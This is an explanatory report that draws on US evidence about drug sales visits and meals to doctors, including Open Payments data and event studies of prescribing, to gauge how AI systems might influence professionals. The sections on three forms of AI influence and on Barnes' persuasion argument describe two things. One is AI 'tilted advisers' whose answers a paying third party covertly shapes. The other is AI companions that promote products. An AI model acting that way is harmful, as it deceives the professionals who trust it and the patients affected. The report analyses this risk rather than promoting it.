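# AI influence on professional decision makers, judged by the evidence from drug marketing to doctors

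## Drug sales visits and the comparison with AI

In detailing, a drug company's sales representative promotes a drug to a doctor in person, often over a meal. The practice took its modern form in the 1940s. Drug companies in the United States must report the meals, and insurers keep records of prescriptions, so economists have measured the effect of detailing more closely than that of almost any other attempt to sway expert judgment. Software firms now sell AI systems that do parts of the representative's job, and professionals in many fields ask AI systems questions about their work, with answers that a seller would like to influence. There is much less evidence about the influence of these systems, and the evidence on detailing is the nearest thing to a guide.

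### What happens in a visit

A representative, or rep, brings lunch to the practice, talks about a drug while the doctor eats, and leaves brochures and often free samples. Reps still make these visits. *Why I stopped accepting pharmaceutical-sponsored lunches* (Lesaca, 2026) describes a rep who had recently brought lunch to a psychiatrist's office to present a new drug.

Fugh-Berman, a physician who studies drug marketing, and Ahari, a former rep, write in *Following the Script* (2007) that companies pick reps for being presentable and outgoing, then train them to assess a doctor's personality and report back. Scientific training matters less. A former rep quoted in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* (2005) had no science background, and neither did most of the reps she knew, but doctors still came to her with patients' charts to ask for advice.

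Drug reps tailor their message, which means they fit its content to the person who receives it. Fugh-Berman and Ahari write that with a friendly doctor, the rep leans on the friendship and asks for prescriptions as a favor. With a doctor who wants evidence, the rep brings journal reprints and respectfully asks to be taught. If a doctor refuses to see reps, the rep feeds and flatters the office staff and hopes that they will pass the message on. Afterwards, the rep enters whatever came up, such as a child's name or a taste for Russian novels, into a company database. Targeting is the earlier decision about which professionals to approach. In the system that Fugh-Berman and Ahari describe, companies ranked doctors from one to ten by how many prescriptions they wrote, and reps ignored those at the bottom.

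The company can then check whether the lunch changed what the doctor prescribes. In the 2000s most American pharmacies sold their prescription records to data firms. The largest of these firms, IMS Health (now part of IQVIA), obtained records of about 70% of the prescriptions filled at community pharmacies. The records left out patients' names and identified doctors only by number, but the data firms could match the numbers to names using the American Medical Association's master list of physicians, which the association licensed out. A rep could therefore see how many of a doctor's patients got the promoted drug, how many got a competitor's, and how this changed over time. The former rep said in 2005 that companies knew "to the dime" what each doctor prescribed. Where such data aren't for sale, firms find other ways to track prescribing. In *Characterizing the interaction between physicians,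 pharmacists and pharmaceutical representatives* (2017), reps in a middle-income country said that a friendly pharmacist would name the doctors who had stopped prescribing their product.

### How much of it there is

Open Payments is the US federal database in which drug and device firms must report payments and meals given to doctors. Since 2021 it has also covered nurse practitioners, physician assistants and a few similar professions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programs, publishes each year's records the following June. For 2025, CMS's *Data Overview* lists a total of $14.67 billion from 1,833 companies, in 17.07 million records that name 667,898 physicians. That is the highest yearly total, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026).

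Most of this money, $9.5 billion, went to research rather than sales visits. Another $1.25 billion was the value of ownership stakes that doctors and their families held in the companies. The remaining $3.92 billion was what CMS calls general payments, which cover consulting and speaking fees, travel, gifts and meals.

Meals account for a very large share of the drug industry's contact with physicians, though only a small share of the money. *The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising* (Marquardt and Ryan, 2023) reports that the industry bought physicians 9.4 million meals in 2019 for $246 million, about $26 each, and that no other form of paid promotion reached as many physicians. *Quantifying Industry Spending on Promotional Events Using Open Payments Data* (Grundy, Held and colleagues, 2024) counted three or more meal records as one event if they shared a company, product, state,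 date and dollar amount. It found 1,154,806 such events in 2022, four fifths of them lunches at $10 to $30 a head. The events cost $137.5 million, about 52% of all meal spending on the physicians and advanced practice nurses in the data, which puts total meal spending near $264 million. The event count is an estimate, and the researchers could match 74% of 227 dinners that nurse practitioners' associations had advertised.

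Much of this activity depends on people meeting in person, as the pandemic showed. According to CMS's *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026), general payments fell from $3.72 billion in 2019 to $2.19 billion in 2020 and the number of records fell by about 40%, while research payments rose.

Even a cheap lunch can enter the database. CMS's *Data Collection* lists the 2026 thresholds as $13.82 for a single item, or $138.13 over the year, after which every item counts. The median doctor with any payments received $48 over the decade to 2022, according to Lown Institute's *More than half of doctors receive industry payments, with some making millions*. CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026) explains that disclosure does not mean a relationship is improper and that the program does not prohibit any payments. The database covers only things of value, so a rep who visits without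 food or gifts leaves no entry, and nobody records what any rep said.

### Why doctors make a useful test case

Doctors should be hard to sway because they have years of training in the subject the rep discusses, owe duties to their patients, and know that the rep is selling. In a survey of 2,608 practicing physicians that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, 74% called the information from reps very or somewhat useful, but only 9% called it very accurate. An effect that persists despite this much training and suspicion is unlikely to be limited to gullible people.

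In another respect, doctors may be easier to influence than ordinary buyers. The patient or an insurer pays for the drug, so a doctor who switches to a more expensive one loses no money. Many other professionals are in the same position, such as purchasing officers, who spend their employer's money, and financial advisers, who invest their clients' money.

The main advantage of drug marketing as a comparison is its detailed records. Each prescription is a dated decision by a named person, and researchers can compare it with the dated records of meals that the same person accepted. Marquardt and Ryan did this for eight new drugs with large sales campaigns, linking Open Payments to the prescriptions that doctors wrote under Medicare Part D, the federal drug insurance for older and disabled Americans. Few other professions leave comparable records. However, the data cover a narrow kind of decision.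 Choosing between two similar drugs is routine, and a nudge that works there might fail on a surgeon deciding whether to operate or a judge deciding a sentence.

### Three forms of AI influence

Here, an AI system aimed at an individual professional means one that somebody deploys or pays for to change that person's decisions at work. It can take three forms, which differ in what the professional sees.

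In the mildest use of AI in drug sales, a human rep still visits the doctor, and AI helps by suggesting whom to see, picking the material or drafting the follow-up. Deloitte's *Can AI help biopharma sales reps become more effective?* describes this arrangement, with judgment, trust and relationships left to the rep.

An AI seller talks to the professional directly. Doceree's *AI agents built exclusively for pharma* offers drug companies "brand-trained" agents that converse with health professionals on a drug's own website and through other channels. SynthioLabs' launch post, *World's first AI medical expert for pharma GTM teams*, offers an AI that screens physicians, discusses guidelines and evidence with them, and books follow-up meetings with the client's medical and sales staff. Both pages are advertisements, so they show that the products are on sale but not whether they change what doctors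 prescribe.

The tilted adviser is an AI system that a professional consults as a neutral source, although a third party has paid to influence its answers, its choice of evidence or the material shown beside its answers. The doctor may not know that anyone is selling. AI advisers already have a large audience. IQVIA's *The evolution of pharma engagement as AI becomes a front door* (2026) cites a count of more than 750 Chinese healthcare institutions that had deployed the large language model DeepSeek-R1 by May 2025. (A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and holds conversations.) It reports no payments to influence the model's answers there. But drug companies have an obvious reason to care what AI systems tell doctors, and some AI tools for doctors already depend on advertising revenue.

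### What carries over from medicine, and what does not

Two kinds of evidence from drug marketing apply to AI. The first is the effect per contact, which is the percentage change in a professional's use of the promoted option caused by one visit, meal or message. A central estimate for sales visits, known as detailing, is about 4 percent. The second is evidence on why visits work. An AI can provide the same information about a drug as a rep, but if visits work because doctors feel obliged to someone who bought them lunch, most of the effect could be absent with an AI.

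The lack of a meal and a personal bond suggests a weaker effect for AI sellers and tilted advisers, though the assisted seller keeps both. Bhadraj and Mangalasserri (2026), in *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, reviewed 23 studies and policy documents and concluded that direct contact with reps remains central, while digital detailing mostly adds access and frequency. Their review maps the literature without estimating effects, so it cannot establish how much of the influence would remain without a human visitor.

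AI's lower cost, however, would let a firm reach more doctors. According to Fugh-Berman and Ahari, a company in the mid-2000s spent about $150,000 a year on each rep who visited primary care doctors. In the model Marquardt and Ryan use, a firm visits every doctor whose expected extra prescriptions are worth more than the visit costs. Suppose a visit costs $200 and each extra prescription earns the firm $50. The visit covers its cost only if the doctor is likely to write at least four more prescriptions. If an AI conversation costs five cents, one extra prescription per thousand conversations covers the cost of them all, and the firm has no reason to leave any doctor out. SynthioLabs makes this argument in its sales pitch: "engage every physician, not just the top tier."

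An AI seller is also available at any hour, which Doceree advertises as "continuous presence", while a rep gets a few minutes on a day that suits the practice. A doctor can ask an AI adviser a question with the patient still in the room, just before choosing a drug. But making messages cheaper to send doesn't give doctors more attention to spare. A doctor who has no time for reps may have none for a chatbot on a drug's website either. That is a reason to expect more influence from tilted advisers, which doctors choose to open.

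### How researchers isolate the effect

Selection is the main obstacle. Firms approach doctors who already prescribe more, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of visits. Suppose visited doctors write 30 prescriptions a month for a drug and unvisited doctors write 20. If the firm chose the visited doctors because they were already writing 29, the visits added only one, although the difference between the groups is ten. For all eight drugs that Marquardt and Ryan studied, companies favored doctors with more experience of prescribing the drug and strongly preferred those they had visited before.

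An event study solves part of this problem. It compares how the same people change after a dated event with how others who did not experience it change over the same period. Suppose doctors who accept a lunch go from 20 prescriptions a month to 26, while similar doctors without a lunch go from 20 to 25. The drug was spreading anyway, which accounts for five of the six extra prescriptions. The estimated effect of the lunch is therefore one prescription a month, or 4 percent more than the 25 those doctors would have written without it. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between doctors, but the timing of the lunch can still bias the result. If reps bring lunch just when a doctor has taken on a clinic full of suitable patients, prescriptions would have risen without it, so researchers check that the two groups were following parallel trends in the months before.

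In a natural experiment, a change made for other reasons lets researchers isolate a cause. For example, one of two similar hospitals might restrict sales visits as a matter of general policy. If its doctors see two reps a year and write 95 prescriptions for some drug, while doctors at the other see ten reps and write 100, the eight extra visits account for five prescriptions. In a real version of this, Marquardt and Ryan use the location of academic medical centers with strict conflict-of-interest rules to predict which doctors get fewer visits, and they compare doctors of the same specialty with similar patients. The method works only if the rules affect prescribing through the visits and in no other way. If strict hospitals also attract doctors who distrust new drugs, the estimated effect of visits is too high.

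Studies of drug marketing tend to report changes in percent, while studies of AI persuasion tend to report them in percentage points, and the same change can look very different in the two units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 25% is 5 percentage points, or 25 percent. If a drug has 2% of its market, a 4 percent increase raises its share to 2.08%, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

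### The early argument about AI persuasion

Writers on AI safety first argued about persuasion without numbers of this kind. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes set out the case by drawing on politics, propaganda and advertising, but not drug marketing. She found the evidence on existing methods mixed. Political canvassing seemed to do little, and only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Barnes also argued that evolution should have left few easy tricks to find, because people who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have fared badly.

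Barnes was worried because friends and partners probably shape our views far more than advertisements do, and AI could make plentiful the personal attention whose supply now limits persuasion. In one scenario, marketers pay AI providers to have the providers' AI companions promote products, which is close to the tilted adviser. Barnes also estimated the probability that each of three capabilities would arrive at least a year before AI that can plan over long periods. Barnes gave 15% to an AI that people come to trust above other sources, even after a warning that it may be lying, and 30% each to a companion as influential as a charismatic partner and an assistant that people rely on for advice they cannot check. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers".

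The evolutionary defense against persuasion covers important decisions, short encounters and people we have no reason to trust. None of these conditions applies when a drug rep who has brought a doctor lunch for years asks for a small change in a routine choice. Results from politics may also understate how much a seller can influence a professional, because party loyalty is hard to change, while nobody's identity depends on which blood thinner they prescribe.

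Barnes did recognize the measurement problem. A developer can easily ask people for their opinion right after a conversation with an AI and train the system on the answers. At $20 an hour per participant, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations. But those opinions may not last, and people may not act on them. Prescription records show what doctors prescribed each month after a sales rep's visit.

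## How much a sales visit or a meal changes prescribing

### Doctors who accept meals prescribe more of the drug

The simplest way to use these records is to compare doctors who accepted a meal with doctors who did not. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues did this for 279,669 physicians in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016). They picked the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes: statins (which lower cholesterol), two kinds of heart and blood pressure drug, and antidepressants. In the last five months of 2013, the physicians received 63,524 payments related to these drugs. Of these, 95% were meals, and the average value was under $20.

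DeJong and colleagues found that doctors who had accepted a single meal chose the promoted drug more often than other doctors. They report the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of choosing something else. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that the odds of choosing the promoted drug were twice as high for doctors who had accepted a meal.

| Promoted drug | Average share of its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Approximate share after one meal |
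|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (statin) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (beta blocker) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (antidepressant) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The figures in the last column are a little rough because they come from applying the odds ratio to an average share that already includes doctors who accepted meals. The antidepressant's share more than doubles, but the increase is less than one percentage point.

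Selection could explain much of this. TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe*, an article on a cardiology news site, lists what the researchers adjusted for, including specialty, region, practice size and each doctor's general taste for brand-name drugs. The list does not include how much the doctor already prescribed the promoted drug, which companies use to decide whom to feed. The meals date from August to December 2013, but the prescriptions cover all of 2013, so many were written before the meal that supposedly caused them. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed still more of the drug, which could mean either that meals work or that reps keep going back to their best customers. DeJong and colleagues describe the finding as an association, "not a cause-and-effect relationship".

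Most earlier research had the same weakness. Spurling and colleagues (2010) reviewed it in *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* and could not determine whether information from drug companies raises, lowers or has no effect on the frequency, cost or quality of prescribing. The results they collected vary widely. After doctors attended one sponsored meeting, prescriptions of a drug discussed there rose from 81 to 272. After three sponsored courses, the increases were 5.6%, 12.4% and 18.7%. For temazepam, a sleeping pill, neither sponsored meetings nor mail from the company was detectably associated with prescribing.

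A later review, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (2017), also reports mixed results. Doctors who took company money to attend symposia or do research were more likely to ask their hospital to stock the company's drug, but attending paid lunches had no significant association with such requests. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* covers 667,278 physicians and again links payments to the prescribing of expensive drugs with little apparent extra benefit. If companies choose doctors who already like their drugs, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove that bias.

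### Following the same doctor over time

In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2020), the economists Carey, Lieber and Miller compared each doctor's prescribing before and after the first payment. They linked nearly four million payments, for 574 drugs, to the prescriptions of a random fifth of Medicare Part D patients from 2013 to 2015. They counted anything of value in the database as a payment. More than 95% of the payments were food, worth $16 on average, and about 80% of all payments were below $20.

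Their event study breaks a doctor's monthly prescribing of a drug into parts:

*prescribing = usual level for this doctor and drug + general level of the drug that month + effect of the months since the first payment + adjustment for rivals' payments + chance*

The first term gives every combination of doctor and drug its own baseline. A psychiatrist who has always put many patients on one antipsychotic has a high baseline for that drug, and only prescribing above that baseline counts as an effect of a payment. The second term removes changes that affect all doctors, such as those caused by a national television campaign. These adjustments matter because, before any payment, patients of doctors who would later receive one already spent 9% more than patients of doctors who never did.

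Carey and colleagues used only payments from August 2014 onwards, a year after the database begins, to be reasonably sure that each first payment really was the first. In the twelve months before the payment, prescribing by recipients and non-recipients followed similar trends. Recipients began to prescribe more in the month of the payment. The increase built up slowly, which Carey and colleagues attribute to doctors usually writing prescriptions at appointments. Even a doctor who decides to switch every patient has to wait for them to come in. The number of patients on the drug stayed higher for about nine months and then returned to its earlier level.

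In the March 2021 revision of the paper, the number of patients on the promoted drug was 1.8% higher over the first year, and spending on it was 7.6% higher. Spending rose by about $18 a month on an average of $230, or $235 over the year. It rose by a larger percentage than the number of patients because drugs costing more than $225 per patient per month account for most of the effect. The number of patients is a better measure of how far a seller can change a professional's choices than spending, which is more useful for estimating what the seller gains.

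An increase of 1.8% is very small for any one doctor. In the sample it is 0.024 of a patient a month. The sample contains a fifth of Part D patients, and Part D covers about 30% of American retail drug spending, so if a doctor's other patients are affected equally, the whole practice has about 0.4 of an extra patient on the drug at any time. Over a year, that is roughly five extra months of treatment for one person. Carey and colleagues cite an experiment by Epstein and Ketcham, who gave doctors software that showed drug information, including the paperwork insurers required for each drug. The paperwork affected doctors' choices more than a marketing contact in the past month did.

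Even this small effect usually takes more than one lunch. Doctors who got a first payment for a drug averaged 2.8 payments for it over twelve months, and the estimates measure the combined effect of those payments. If every payment contributed equally, each contact would add about 0.6% more patients and 2.7% more spending. These are rough figures, since an early visit may have more effect than a later one. Visits without food leave no record. They account for part of the measured effect if reps make them to the same doctors they feed, but they make the estimate too low if reps make them to doctors in the comparison group.

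The figure of about 4 percent for a sales visit comes from the February 2020 draft by Carey and colleagues. In that version, spending rose by slightly less than 4 percent, or $121 over the first year, and peaked about six months after the payment. By March 2021 they had changed which first payments they counted and how they controlled for rivals, and the estimate had nearly doubled. The increase in patients over the first six months changed less, from 1.3 percent to 2.2 percent. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024), a separate study of cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves, matches the older figure. It found that prescribing rose 4 percent in the twelve months after a payment, with the increase starting abruptly in the month of the payment and fading within a year. Four percent is therefore still a fair middle value, but in the Part D data it reflects a year with nearly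 three payments rather than a single meal.

The size of the payment made little difference. Carey and colleagues found that spending rose by $11 a month in the first six months and $22 a month in the rest of the year for payments of up to $20, compared with $12 and $23 for payments of all sizes.

### What a visit earns for the company

Carey and colleagues also estimated what a company gets back. They put the cost of one more visit at $213, of which $195 is the rep's time and travel and $18 is the payment. To cover all of a doctor's patients, they multiplied the $235 of extra spending by five to account for the sampling and by ten thirds to account for patients outside Part D. Taking off 22% for the rebates companies pay to insurers left $3,051 in extra revenue. At $213 each, 2.8 visits cost $596, so every dollar spent brought in about $5.12, a return of 412%. The same steps in the February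 2020 draft, starting from $121, gave $2.64 per dollar.

Carey and colleagues call the calculation speculative, and it depends heavily on the figure of $213 a visit, which is the cost of sending an existing rep to one more doctor. The average cost of a visit, including the whole sales force, could be up to ten times higher. At $2,130 a visit, the 2.8 visits would cost almost $6,000 and the company would lose money on them. The calculation also ignores the cost of making the drug. But Carey and colleagues point out that the return would be higher if a visit to one doctor also changed what that doctor's colleagues prescribed.

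Competition also affects how much a payment changes prescribing. In the February 2020 draft, Carey and colleagues found that when a rival in the same class also paid the doctor, spending on the first company's drug fell by about $2 a month over the next six months, too little to distinguish from zero, and by $10.53 a month after that. The company's own payment had raised spending by $5.67 a month in the first six months and $12.47 a month after that, so the rival's payment offset much of the later gain. In classes where companies promoted five drugs or fewer, a payment raised spending by 12%, three times the overall estimate in that draft. The 2021 revision uses rivals' payments only as a control, so the evidence that they offset a company's own payments is weaker than the evidence that payments raise spending.

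In 81% of the cases where a doctor received a payment for a drug, the doctor received none for any other drug in its class, so there was no rival payment to offset the first. If AI made it cheap for rival companies to reach the same doctor, more of their messages would cancel out, and each company could gain less than the effect of a single rep suggests.

### Whether patients got worse drugs

An increase in prescribing is not necessarily bad for patients, because a rep may have told the doctor about a better drug. Carey and colleagues tested this in three drug classes where trials use a common measure of success: the fall in LDL cholesterol for statins, the fall in blood pressure for drugs called ARBs, and the fall in a standard symptom score for antipsychotics. They scored each drug from the medical literature, then averaged the scores across everything a doctor prescribed in the class,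 weighting each drug by days of treatment.

In the 2021 revision of their paper, Carey and colleagues found no measurable change in the average effectiveness of the drugs doctors prescribed after a payment. Their data rule out an average fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of effectiveness scores within a drug class. In the 2017 draft, which used payments that fourteen companies had disclosed under legal settlements, they found that doctors prescribed somewhat more effective drugs after a payment. In the February 2020 draft, they found a fall that was statistically significant but too small to matter to a patient. The direction of the change depends on the data and the method, and the change is not large in any of the three versions.

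Carey and colleagues list the test's limits. One score per drug cannot show whether the right patient got it, and the score leaves out side effects. Companies may also have kept bad trial results out of the literature. For cancer drugs, survival is a more direct measure. Carey, Daly and Li found no improvement in patients' survival from the extra prescribing, even though doctors who received a payment began treating patients with a lower expected risk of death.

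The second test is whether doctors who accept payments switch patients to a generic once a drug's patent expires and other companies can sell the same drug, usually for much less. DeJong told TCTMD that the median Part D patient paid $1 a month for a preferred generic, while preferred brand-name drugs averaged $38. A doctor who keeps patients on the brand after a generic is available is serving the company at the patient's expense. Carey and colleagues followed five major drugs that lost their patents during the study, including the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. Six months after the first generic version of Abilify appeared, it made up about 70% of the days of treatment. For all five drugs, doctors who had accepted payments moved patients to the generic at least as fast as other doctors.

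This is a fairly easy test for doctors to pass. State laws allow, and sometimes require, pharmacists to replace a brand with its generic, so the switch often happens without the doctor. Companies also stop paying for lunches when a patent is about to expire. The February 2020 draft includes a harder case. Before the patent on the dementia drug Namenda ran out, its maker introduced an extended-release version that patients took once a day instead of twice. Pharmacists could not automatically replace this version with the generic. By the end of 2015, it made up 64% of prescribing by doctors who had accepted payments for either version, and 37% by those who had not. Carey and colleagues did not use separate baselines here, so some of the gap may come from which doctors the company chose. Still, the case suggests that a test of whether marketing harms patients should look at products a company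 is currently promoting, rather than those it has stopped promoting.

### How the effect fades

The effect of a visit wears off, so its size depends on how long one keeps counting. A common way to describe this is to let a fixed share of the effect survive from each month to the next:

*extra prescriptions over n months = b × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) = b × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)*

Here *b* is the number of extra prescriptions in the month of the visit, and *k* is the share that survives each month. *Informational Shocks, Off-Label Prescribing, and the Effects of Physician Detailing* (Shapiro, 2018) used a model of this kind for the antipsychotic Seroquel, with data linking sales visits to doctors' medical charts. Carey and colleagues quote its values as 0.1224 for *b* and 0.6 for *k*. A visit therefore adds 0.122 prescriptions in its first month, 0.073 in the second and 0.044 in the third. Over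 twelve months the total is 0.305, or roughly one extra prescription for every three visits.

The average doctor in the data wrote 0.427 Seroquel prescriptions a month, or 5.124 a year. Dividing 0.305 by 5.124 gives an increase of 6 percent. Carey and colleagues report 14 percent from the same numbers, which appears to be a mistake. They may have divided 0.305 by the monthly average and then divided the result by the yearly average, which gives 14 percent.

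The same visit looks very different over different periods:

| Months counted | Extra prescriptions | Usual prescriptions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.427 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.240 | 1.281 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.292 | 2.562 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.305 | 5.124 | 6% |

An experiment that records people's choices right after a conversation with an AI corresponds most closely to the top row. Comparing its result with a yearly figure for sales visits would make the AI look several times stronger than it is.

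Under this formula, a company can sustain the effect by sending the rep back. With monthly visits, the accumulated effect levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.6), or two and a half times the effect of one visit in its first month. If the visits stop, about a fifth of that remains three months later. The formula gives every visit the same effect, but real visits may differ. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017), a review that pooled six studies, describes one by Sondergaard and colleagues in which a rep's first visit raised the odds that a general practitioner favored the drug by a factor of 2.39. The second visit raised them by a further factor of 1.51, and the third made no clear difference. Sondergaard and colleagues could not rule out that reps went first to the practices most likely to adopt the drug. If the pattern is real,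 a seller with unlimited cheap contacts would soon have little more to gain from contacting the same doctor.

Spending in the Medicare data also rises more slowly than the formula implies, with larger increases in the second half of the year than in the first. This is partly because of repeat visits and partly because the measure includes refills, so a patient who starts a drug in March and keeps refilling the prescription still counts in September.

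### Why the estimates differ

Several other studies also follow the same doctors over time. In *Are Physicians Easy Marks?* (2004), Mizik and Jacobson studied three widely prescribed drugs. Their model estimates from the data how fast the effect of a visit fades, instead of assuming that a constant share is lost each period. Carey and colleagues read the results as showing that visits raised new prescriptions by 3.6 to 11.8 percent over six months, depending on the drug. According to a summary from the University of Washington, where Jacobson worked, the study covered about 74,000 physicians over two years and found "very small to modest" effects. The summary also gives the typical length of a visit as two to five minutes, which makes even a modest effect rather impressive.

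*Effects of Physician-Directed Pharmaceutical Promotion on Prescription Behaviors* (Datta and Dave, 2017) also found a small effect, mostly on whether a doctor prescribes the drug at all and less on how often. Agha and Zeltzer found that small payments to doctors raised prescribing of blood thinners by roughly 10 percent.

| Study | Drugs | Estimated increase | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues, 2021 revision | 574 drugs in Medicare Part D | 1.8% in patients, 7.6% in spending | One year, 2.8 payments on average |
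| Carey, Daly and Li | Cancer drugs | 4% in prescribing | One year after a payment |
| Mizik and Jacobson | Three common drugs | 3.6% to 11.8% in new prescriptions | Six months |
| Shapiro, recalculated | Seroquel | 6% in prescriptions | One year after one visit |

The estimates in the table differ more than they appear to, because they cover different numbers of contacts. Shapiro's 6 percent is the effect of a single visit, while the 1.8 percent in the top row is the effect of almost three payments. With Shapiro's values, three visits spread evenly over a year would raise Seroquel prescriptions by about 17 percent, several times the average effect for all drugs.

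Some of the difference must come from which drugs were studied. Researchers who study one product tend to pick an important one with a large sales campaign, whereas the 574 drugs include many that doctors already knew well. If visits mainly persuade doctors to try a drug, as Datta and Dave's result suggests, persuading the same number of doctors will also produce a larger percentage increase for a new drug that few doctors use than for an established one.

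The estimated effect also depends on which outcome is measured. New prescriptions respond faster than total prescriptions, because the total includes patients who have taken the drug for years and whose treatment the doctor has no reason to revisit. Reps have also found it harder to get in to see doctors. The Seroquel data run from 2001 to 2006, and many academic hospitals have since barred reps from their premises. A visit in 2014 may have been shorter than one in 2004, or the doctor more suspicious.

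The estimate for all drugs is probably the better starting point for predicting what an average seller would achieve with AI aimed at professionals. The estimates for single drugs are a better guide to a determined campaign for one new product.

### When companies change their targets

A fixed baseline removes only what stays the same about a doctor, so the estimate can still be wrong if companies change whom they visit over time. Suppose an insurer in one county starts covering a drug in July, and the company sends its reps there the same month. A doctor in the county goes from 10 patients on the drug to 13, and two of the three extra patients are taking it because of the new coverage. The doctor's baseline is still 10, so the estimated effect of the reps includes all three. Adjusting for national trends does not fix this, because the change is local. Checking the months before the visit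 does not help either, because the coverage had not started yet.

Some evidence suggests that companies do react this way. In the February 2020 draft, Carey and colleagues found that in classes with more than five promoted drugs, companies were paying doctors who had already begun to cut back on their product. They suggest the companies were trying to limit losses. In such cases, a before-and-after comparison understates the effect of a visit. If a doctor was going to drop from 10 patients to 6 and a visit keeps the number at 8, the comparison shows a loss of two patients even though the visit saved two.

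Shapiro's study is less exposed to the problem because much of the variation in visits came from outside the doctor's practice. Favorable scientific news about Seroquel prompted the company to send reps to many more primary care doctors, and most of those doctors got their first visit some time after the news. Grennan and colleagues worked around the problem by using hospital bans on sales reps to study statins. They found that a meal raised cardiologists' prescribing by roughly 70 percent, many times the estimates from fixed baselines. Their figure covers one class of drug and one specialty, but it does not suggest that better methods would make the effect disappear.

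## Why sales visits work

A sales rep's visit could raise prescribing because the doctor learns something about the drug, likes the rep, feels indebted after a free lunch, or remembers the drug when a suitable patient comes in. The reason determines how much of the effect an AI could reproduce and whether patients benefit. If visits mainly taught doctors which drug suits which patient, patients should end up on better drugs, but Carey and colleagues found no measurable improvement.

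### A model of the doctor's choice

Marquardt and Ryan built a model that separates learning from everything else a visit does. In it, a doctor's utility from prescribing a drug, meaning how attractive the drug is compared with the next best treatment, has three parts:

*utility = θD + μ − ψσ²*

Here *D* is 1 if a rep has visited and 0 if not, so *θ* is the direct effect of the visit. It covers anything that makes the drug more appealing without changing what the doctor believes about it, such as loyalty to the brand. The doctor's best guess at the drug's quality is *μ*, and *σ²* is the variance of that guess, a measure of how unsure the doctor is. The remaining symbol, *ψ*, is how much the doctor dislikes being unsure. The doctor prescribes the drug if utility is above zero, but only after hearing of the drug in the first place:

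*chance of prescribing = chance of knowing about the drug × chance that utility is above zero*

A visit raises the chance of knowing about the drug to 100%. It also gives the doctor a report on the drug's quality, which Marquardt and Ryan assume is noisy but accurate on average. The doctor combines this report with the earlier belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence:

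*new μ = old μ + (report − old μ) × old σ² / (old σ² + s²)*

*1 / new σ² = 1 / old σ² + 1 / s²*

Suppose the drug's true quality is 5, the rep reports it correctly, the variance of the report, *s²*, is 4, and *ψ* is 0.5. A doctor who is new to the drug guesses its quality at 2, with a variance of 4, so utility is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and the doctor is undecided. The visit moves the guess to 3.5 and cuts the variance to 2, which raises utility to 2.5. For an experienced doctor who already puts the quality at 5, with a variance of 1, the visit raises utility only from 4.5 to 4.6. A second visit to the first doctor adds about 0.8, a third as much as the first visit. Both doctors also get the whole of *θ*.

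Marquardt and Ryan draw four predictions from the model. If visits work mainly by informing doctors, a visit should have more effect on doctors who had not heard of the drug, on doctors with less experience of it, and on doctors with a low opinion of it, and repeated visits to the same doctor should have less and less effect. In that case, a company that sends reps where they add the most prescriptions would have them seek out doctors who were new to the drug or skeptical of it, and seldom return to the same doctor.

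### The test on eight new drugs

The drugs were three inhalers for chronic lung disease, three long-acting insulins, an osteoporosis drug and an antipsychotic, all launched between 2014 and 2017. For each doctor, Marquardt and Ryan measured the new drug's share of treatment for patients with the relevant disease. To isolate the effect of visits, they used each practice's distance from the nearest academic medical center with strict conflict-of-interest rules.

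The researchers had no survey of what doctors thought of the drugs, so they inferred doctors' opinions from their prescribing. Using doctors at the strict centers as experts, they calculated how much of a drug a doctor with a given mix of patients should prescribe. They treated doctors who prescribed more than that as having a high opinion of the drug.

Visits did affect doctors who had never prescribed the drug. In the latest estimates, from Marquardt and Ryan's 2026 appendix, a visit raised these doctors' chance of prescribing it by 13 to 31 percentage points for seven of the eight drugs. That fits the idea that some of them had not known about it. The comparisons between doctors went the other way. The figures below are in percentage points of the promoted drug's share of treatment.

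| If visits work by informing, their effect should be | What Marquardt and Ryan found |
|---|---|
| Larger for doctors who have never prescribed the drug | 3.2 to 10.7 points larger for doctors who had prescribed it |
| Smaller for doctors with more experience of it | 0.45 to 2.4 points larger for each extra year's supply prescribed in the previous year |
| Smaller for doctors with a high opinion of it | 1.1 to 8.2 points larger for each standard deviation above the expert level |
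| Smaller as years go by | Larger for most drugs; for the inhaler Anoro, 0.4 points in the launch year and 4.2 points five years later |

The first row is new. In the January 2024 draft, Marquardt and Ryan could not tell for most of the drugs whether doctors who had already prescribed them responded differently from those who had not. The results on experience and opinion hardly changed between the versions, but the wording became more cautious. In the abstract of the May 2025 revision, Marquardt and Ryan still reported "strong evidence to the contrary" on learning. In the published abstract, they report limited support for learning as the dominant mechanism and add that the evidence cannot rule it out.

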